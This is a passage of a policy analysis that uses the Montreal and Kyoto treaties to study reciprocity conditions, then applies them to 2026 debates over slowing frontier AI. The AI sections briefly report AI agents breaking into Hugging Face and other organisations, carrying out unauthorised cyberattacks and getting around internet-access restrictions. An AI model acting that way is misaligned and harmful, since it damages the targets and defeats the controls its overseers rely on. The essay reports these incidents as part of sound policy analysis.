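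The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UNEP, 1987) offers a better model for developing countries. It let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year delay the cuts by ten years, but its use could not exceed that level in the meantime. Under this binding limit, a country of 100 million people that used 10 million kilograms a year could at most triple its consumption, to 30 million. Eligibility depended partly on a measurable level of use, a test that the climate convention's lists lacked.

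A climate treaty that copied these terms might well have met clause (A) as Byrd explained it, because developing countries that joined would have had numerical ceilings from the start and dated reductions later. The Reagan administration had itself accepted a grace period up to 2000 "to encourage participation by all countries" in its negotiating guidance of June 1987 (White House, 1987).

### By when

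If a condition has no deadline, states can leave it unmet indefinitely without having to refuse. The test-ban treaty sets no date by which the 44 states must decide, and after 30 years it is still not in force. A deadline creates a different risk if nothing happens when it passes. The EU's offer of an extra cut applied to emissions in 2020, so anyone who wanted to avoid the cut only had to wait until it was too late to make it.

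The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if enough countries had ratified it by then, and otherwise 90 days after enough had. A late start would have postponed the initial freeze on consumption, but not the later reductions of 20 percent by 1994 and 50 percent by 1999.

If the threshold had been reached in 1992, companies would have avoided the freeze for three years but then had only about two years to prepare for the 20 percent cut. Stalling would have made their schedule steeper, which reduced the incentive to stall. In practice, they gained no extra time. A treaty-series note reproduced by Qanoon confirms that enough ratifications had arrived by 1 January 1989.

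A fixed delay also differs from a promise to negotiate later because it sets a date. Under the Montreal Protocol, an American company could work out when its competitors in a developing country would face the same cuts. The State Department's plan for Kyoto included no such date.

### Who judges

For all three treaties, the official who judges ratification is a depositary, who receives the documents and counts them. The United Nations' notice of Tonga's ratification, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), gives little more than the country's name, the act and the date. The Secretary-General does not have to decide whether Tonga was sincere or whether its ratification was comparable with any other country's.

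EU governments would have decided for themselves whether other countries had done enough, and would have had to pay for the extra cut if they said yes. A party that judges whether its own condition has been met can always find the response inadequate, even in good faith. The Byrd–Hagel Resolution had a similar weakness because it did not say who would judge whether its conditions had been met.

Some conditions cannot be checked by counting alone. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, but a meeting of the parties could exempt an outside country that complied fully with the controls and submitted data to prove it. The parties were not neutral, since their own companies might compete with that country's, but they had to judge compliance using a defined standard and reported figures.

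The wording also determines the outcome when the judges disagree. The Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. An even split would therefore let the cut go ahead, whereas it would have blocked a cut that needed two-thirds approval. The White House had asked for this kind of automatic reduction in its June guidance, so the American negotiators understood the value of the default.

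### What happens while the party waits

Opponents of a commitment can comfortably wait for its condition to be met if their country does nothing in the meantime. Requiring some action whether or not the condition is met makes delay less attractive to them and can show other countries that the promise is sincere.

The United States prepared to implement the Montreal Protocol before the conditions for its entry into force were met. According to Sofaer and Negroponte, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to propose regulations in December 1987 and finish them by August 1988, with their effective date tied to the treaty's entry into force. Reagan signed the instrument of ratification on 5 April 1988, noting in his statement that "our action alone is not enough" and that 11 nations had to ratify (Reagan Library 1988). The United States had committed itself early, but the treaty would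 not bind it until the threshold was met. For Kyoto, by contrast, Congress used spending riders to stop agencies from preparing before ratification.

The test-ban treaty's supporters have also acted without waiting for it to take effect. The CTBTO reports 307 certified facilities for detecting the explosions the treaty would ban. According to The Korea Times, there have been more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty doesn't explain all of this decline, because the main nuclear powers had other reasons to stop testing. The restraint is also fragile. Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the UN's disarmament chief has warned that a test by one country could prompt others to test.

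Taking a first step unconditionally leaves a government with less to bargain with. The EU promised its 20 percent cut regardless of what others did, so other governments could influence only the last ten percentage points. Some may have thought that too little to justify changing their own plans. But the unconditional promise also meant that Europe still had a target when the offer failed. European emissions in 2020 were more than 30 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

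### Montreal's wording and its costs

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reported only two minutes of debate. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which evidently troubled senators less than those countries' exemption from Kyoto did nine years later.

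In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to domestic costs and benefits. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would bear the same cost and still receive $1,373 billion in benefits. For Kyoto, some of the most influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose overall even if every party complied.

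These figures depend on projections up to 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that EPA may have wanted to show that the treaty was worthwhile. But if EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of 50, they would still have exceeded the costs, even if the United States had acted alone. American supporters therefore did not need a reciprocity condition to protect them from acting alone. In 1987 the Senate had voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, an automatic cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

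Companies' interests changed governments' positions too. Britain resisted controls while its largest CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had exports to protect, and became more willing to accept them as the company saw a market for substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer, backed international limits after progress on substitutes, but warned that production could move to countries outside the treaty.

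Daniel Magraw, commenting on the version published as Sunstein (2008), objected that the comparison played down important differences between the two problems. He also criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. His objection matters for the exact figures, but the estimates could reassure senators without being precise. Sunstein reports that the estimates settled an argument inside the Reagan administration.

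Costs explain less about why other countries joined. The EPA projected that by 2100 the ozone layer would shrink by 50 percent without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent under the treaty. The United States gained from acting alone in the short run but eventually needed the developing countries to join, because their use of the chemicals was growing. Those countries had less reason to accept the same cuts immediately, but the delay, the trade restrictions and later a fund to pay for substitutes gave them reasons to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to create the fund. The treaty's parent convention now has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

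Low costs therefore probably persuaded the Senate, while the wording and the money helped persuade the developing countries. A later vote is consistent with this. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*. The amendment, which limits powerful greenhouse gases used in air conditioners, also gave developing countries more time. Good wording might have made Kyoto's condition easier to meet, but it could not have made Kyoto as good a deal for the United States as Montreal was.

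### A redraft of clause (A)

The Senate could have written its demand on developing countries as follows:

> The United States should join a protocol that limits its emissions for 2008–2012 if China and at least three of Brazil, India, Mexico and South Korea ratify it by 31 December 2002 with binding ceilings on their own emissions for the same years. Each ceiling may exceed the country's present emissions but must be at least 10 percent below its projected emissions without new policies. An expert panel appointed by the parties to the climate convention will publish the projections in advance and report whether the ceilings pass. If the countries ratify late, the American limit will begin 90 days afterwards and still end in 2012. No country's ceiling will bind it until the United States has ratified too. Whatever other countries do, Congress should pass a limit by the end of 1998 on the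 carbon dioxide that new American power stations emit per unit of electricity.

Suppose again that a country emits 100 million tonnes and is on course for 200 million. A ceiling of 180 million would meet the condition and still let the country's emissions grow by 80 percent. A ceiling of 210 million, the empty promise that Kyl feared, would not meet it, because the country is already on course to emit less than that.

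| Change | Cost to a conditional supporter | Cost to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Name five countries and require China plus three others | Industry may move to the countries left out | He can no longer cite refusals by small or poor countries |
| Accept limits on growth | China's emissions may keep rising for years | He loses the argument that a limit must stop development, and so the refusal he was counting on |
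| Set a date, with a rule for lateness | A late deal leaves American industry less time to adjust | Delay no longer postpones the final target |
| Give the judgement to a panel | He must accept findings he disagrees with | He can no longer call every offer inadequate |
| Require a first step regardless | His country bears a small cost even if others refuse | He faces a certain cost instead of an unlikely one |

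The invented numbers from the model of the Senate vote show why the first step matters most. In that model, the opponent lost 10 from a binding limit and 1 from open refusal, while the supporter gained 10 from joint action and lost 5 from acting alone. Suppose each man loses a tenth as much from the power-station rule as he would from the full limit if his country acted alone, so the opponent loses 1 and the supporter loses 0.5.

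If the other countries still have only a 5 percent chance of meeting the condition, the opponent's expected loss from backing the redraft is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.45, so he does better to refuse openly. The supporter's expected gain is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.025, which is just above zero. The two men voted the same way under the original clause, but they now vote differently even though China will probably refuse.

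The supporter loses from this, because the original clause was worth 0.5 to him. He prefers the redraft only if its other changes raise the chance of agreement to at least about 10 percent. At 20 percent, the redraft is worth 1.6 to him.

A sense-of-the-Senate resolution could only have advised Congress to take the first step, so an opponent could still have voted for the redraft and then against the power-station rule. The rule would have taken effect only if both houses had passed it as a law. Clause (B) would also have remained, so an opponent could have claimed that any treaty would seriously harm the economy without having to convince a panel.

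China is the main reason to doubt that the redrafted condition could have been met, because at Kyoto it rejected even an article on voluntary targets. Governments would also still have had to reopen the Berlin Mandate. The redraft addressed China's worry about growth and its reluctance to move first, but not its claim that countries with higher emissions per person should act before it did. The redraft would almost certainly have won fewer than 95 votes, since senators would have had to accept a cost at home, but negotiators could have learned more from that smaller vote.

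## Reciprocity conditions in the debate on slowing AI

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development of their own technology. Politicians who disagreed often pointed to China, as senators had in 1997.

The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that these systems now solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. People who want a slowdown mostly fear losing control of systems more capable than humans. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". Opponents of a slowdown doubt the danger, fear a rival will take the lead, or both.

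### What American officials said about China

Amodei made his case on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the competing companies OpenAI and xAI, voiced similar views.

*Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that President Trump first responded by warning against a slowdown, without ruling out some guardrails. A day later, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". That month he called Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quoted Trump as telling Huang that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", and that critics of AI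 were helping people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. He also said companies could regulate themselves. In the comments Qi reports, Johnson did not say whether he would support a moratorium that China joined, so it is unclear whether he opposes any moratorium or only one without China.

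Trump sounded more open in November, after his party lost both houses of Congress. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a change of tone. But he still opposed any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

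Trump added that "China has no guardrails", which is wrong as stated. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures on generative AI have required many services offered to the public to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. These rules mainly control content, though, and do not limit how capable a system may become. His claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that the rules do not slow development.

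Like clause (A) of the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, Trump's terms make an American limit depend on China. But Byrd wanted China to accept a commitment, while Trump wants the United States to stay ahead. Under Trump's terms, the United States could adopt guardrails even if China adopted none, as long as America kept its lead. A Chinese commitment would not be enough if Americans still expected to fall behind.

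Two governments can satisfy each other's reciprocity conditions by signing on the same day. But if each will accept a limit only on the condition that it stays first, at least one of them has to drop that condition before they can agree.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials were meeting even while Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The next day, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced further talks by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

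ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical. Officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to a "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China", but on AI the two sides agreed to exchange views and information, not to accept reciprocal limits. These duties resemble the reporting that developing countries already owed under the 1992 climate convention, which did not count as a new commitment under clause (A) of Byrd–Hagel.

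On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he wanted relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could become the basis of a common rule, but sharing a test does not oblige either country to use it.

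Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He insisted that this was unrelated to the competition for AI supremacy, in which he wanted American companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

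The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that he would accept a deal with Xi but not rules from an international body, though he did not draw that distinction.

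China's official statements are more favourable to cooperation but just as short of detail. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". In this wording, Xi neither offers a Chinese limit nor makes one conditional on an American limit.

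The Chinese experts in Qi's article for the state-run Global Times were more suspicious, and saw both American positions, slowing down and pressing ahead, as ways to contain China. Qi described Amodei's essay as an effort to protect the American lead. Although these are the views of a newspaper and the experts it chose, not of the Chinese government, American policy gave them some support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

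The chip restrictions also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries stopped where they are now. Equal percentage cuts in emissions would have had a similar drawback for China.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills in the House of Representatives would regulate American developers directly. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*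 (2026). A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

These tests concern the system and the incident, not what developers in China are doing. China might still affect a decision, because the department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

The bill's trigger may be too narrow. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

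The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Much of the argument about it is over whether states could keep their own stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, went further and, in a post that VOA quotes, called for a pause in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027". Her demand did not depend on China either.

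A limit that waits for a treaty would also need more support at home. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majority in the new Senate at 56 to 44. If all 56 supported a law to slow AI, they would usually need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, as well as the President's signature. A treaty with China would need 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans. A president could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, as Obama did for Paris, but would then have less power to impose new duties on companies without Congress.

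### What the companies promised

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

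Like Trump's condition, this one is about staying ahead. It does not require competitors to accept a limit, and if every developer adopted it, at most one of them would ever have to pause. The pause would also use up the lead that justified it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of three months significant. If its competitors keep up their pace, it can start again after about three months.

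The clause does not show Anthropic's motive, since a company might adopt it either because it never wanted to pause or because it believed that pausing alone would help less careful competitors.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Unlike a reciprocity condition, this clause puts the limit in place immediately but allows the company to loosen it if others do not follow. New Zealand's plan at Kyoto included a similar release clause for developing countries.

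In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

Altman's quick response is some evidence that a company can get a competitor to follow by going first. But admitting evaluators is a fairly small concession. Although they may discover a danger, their presence does not by itself slow a company down, so Altman's promise is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would make a larger concession, such as matching a pause.

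Later in September, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Huang and the heads of Google and Meta signed an accord with Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external audits. Because the companies signed together, none had to commit before the others. But they did not promise to slow AI development, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

Some companies did pause part of their work without waiting for competitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a two-week pause in August in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. The company paused more of its work in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training. Both companies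 had recently disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations.

The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible. Companies will accept some disadvantage by pausing alone, at least when their own systems have just caused trouble. But the pauses were partial and mostly short, so they do not show that either company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

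### Which conditions could work

None of the three conditions below settles everything that a workable condition has to settle.

| | Trump's terms for guardrails | Anthropic's terms for a pause | Joint US–China guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nobody, if the United States stays ahead of China | Nobody, if Anthropic is far enough ahead | The United States and China |
| What counts | Avoiding "a deep second position" | A significant lead | Not announced |
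| By when | No date | No date | No date |
| Who judges | Trump, when he decides whether to support a rule | Anthropic | Not announced |
| In the meantime | No required step | Anthropic publishes risk reports | Talks and an incident channel |

Trump's terms may already permit some limits. He told CBS that the United States was "leading number one", and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. A compulsory audit that delayed each American model by a few weeks would not reverse that lead. If Trump applies his condition as he stated it, it rules out only limits that would cause longer delays. But an opponent of regulation could claim that almost any rule would put China ahead, and Trump has not said how much delay he would accept.

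Anthropic's condition is harder to apply because the company cannot be sure how far ahead it is. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. Anthropic might therefore think it had a comfortable lead over OpenAI when it had none, or continue because it wrongly feared that OpenAI had caught up.

The joint guardrails need the consent of only two governments, but those governments have not yet published any terms. A rule on testing before release would be a natural start, since Bessent already expects to share methods. For example, the United States could require three months of testing for every new frontier model whatever China did, and six months if China adopted a matching rule by the end of 2027. Each government could see whether the other had passed its rule, but it would be harder to see whether companies were obeying it.

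Under this rule, Americans would take a first step while waiting, as Reagan's officials did when they prepared regulations before the Montreal Protocol took effect. China would also have something to gain by accepting, because its strongest competitors would then face a longer delay.

### The case against stopping alone

A person who wants AI companies to slow down can sincerely oppose a halt by only one of them. If a careful developer stops, a less careful one may build the same system a little later, with weaker safeguards. The danger would then be much the same, and the careful developer would have less influence over how companies and governments handled it.

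Whether this is right depends on whether the leader's success would prevent a rival's attempt. Suppose a careful developer's attempt to build a very powerful system has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, and a careless rival's attempt has a 15 percent chance. If the careful developer succeeds first and this prevents the rival from trying, the total risk is 10 percent, and stopping would raise it to 15 percent. But if the rival tries anyway and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 23.5 percent, and stopping would lower it to 15 percent.

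Bessent said that an American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Better American systems might well help find and repair weaknesses before Chinese systems exploited them, but they would offer less protection against an American system that its own developer could not control.

ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that a slower United States would soon lose its lead. Chinese companies save time by following American ones. They train their models on the answers that American models produce, a technique called distillation, buy training materials for less once these are no longer new, and learn from American research. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

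The newsletter's main figures come from two research groups. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months, measured by public release. The Institute for Progress estimated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. It attributed about 6.5 months of China's progress to distillation, which explains most of the difference between the 13-month and seven-month figures.

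These estimates matter most for rules on release. If American companies kept developing models but tested each one for six months longer before releasing it, Chinese companies would have six months' less American progress to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that such a delay would probably preserve the gap and might even widen it, and that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

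A complete halt would give up more of the lead. A six-month halt would shrink a seven-month lead to one month if Chinese companies kept up their usual pace, or to four months if they progressed at half that pace because they had less to copy. At half pace, they would catch up if the halt lasted 14 months. The argument for acting alone is therefore much stronger for testing requirements and short pauses than for a long halt.

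The estimates are also uncertain. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, and suspects the true lead is about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure because American companies hold models back. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data others harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections last, the American lead should grow, but withholding a model would do less to slow Chinese companies because they would already be learning less from American releases.

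ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. Applied to the earlier model of the Senate vote, its estimates imply a smaller loss for the supporter from acting alone, so he has less reason to insist on a reciprocity condition.

This reply does not help an individual American company in the same way, because its closest competitors may be other American companies, which can take its customers during a pause even if China stays behind. Congress could remove much of that problem with a law that binds them all at once. A company that says it would slow down if its American competitors did has good reason to support such a law. If it refused, it would look more like an opponent of slowing down.

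### Where the comparison with climate fails

A reciprocity condition on AI could cover far fewer countries than the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, which covered 129 developing countries and did not specify how many had to act. A few companies in the United States and China now build most of the systems in dispute, so a condition could name the two governments whose consent matters most. This makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but also easier for either government to block.

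Other countries still matter as suppliers and as possible future developers. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and materials for AI, and 37 members of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. Data centres could also move to countries without limits, as senators feared in 1997 that factories would. Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, it would reduce the risk of American companies moving their data centres, but not the risk of foreign companies doing so.

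AI also changes too quickly for the kind of process that produced the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol took more than seven years to come into force, and its first targets applied to emissions a decade after governments adopted it. The Chinese lag in AI that ChinaTalk describes is only about seven months. Governments that waited a year for one another to cut emissions would add a year's emissions to a stock built up over more than a century, but if they waited a year to limit AI, companies might build the system that worried governments before the limit took effect. A condition on AI therefore needs a much earlier deadline, or an interim limit while governments negotiate.

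Verification is harder too. Governments can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas it burns, and they can detect a nuclear test from far away because the explosion shakes the ground. It is much harder to tell from outside a data centre whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company that claims to have paused may also have an unreleased model that outsiders don't know about.

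Computing power is probably the closest equivalent to fuel records, since advanced chips are scarce and governments can track many sales. But a Chinese company may rent chips in another country or buy smuggled ones, and inspectors would also need to know how companies were using the chips. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. These difficulties strengthen the sincere case for caution about promises from China, and China could say the same about promises from the United States. They also make steps that outsiders can see, such as passing a law or admitting evaluators, more useful at the start than a secret pause.

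A country bears only a small part of the damage from its own carbon dioxide, but an AI accident may hurt the developer and its country first. The United States might then gain from limiting its own companies even if China did nothing, just as American officials expected the country to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals unilaterally. This reason to act applies only to people who share Amodei's view of the risk, not to those who agree with Trump that an AI takeover is a hoax.

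Some dangers would still cross borders. American limits could make an accident in an American laboratory less likely, but they could not stop a Chinese company from losing control of an AI system or a Chinese hacker from misusing one. The United States needs better defences, China's cooperation, or both to address those two dangers.
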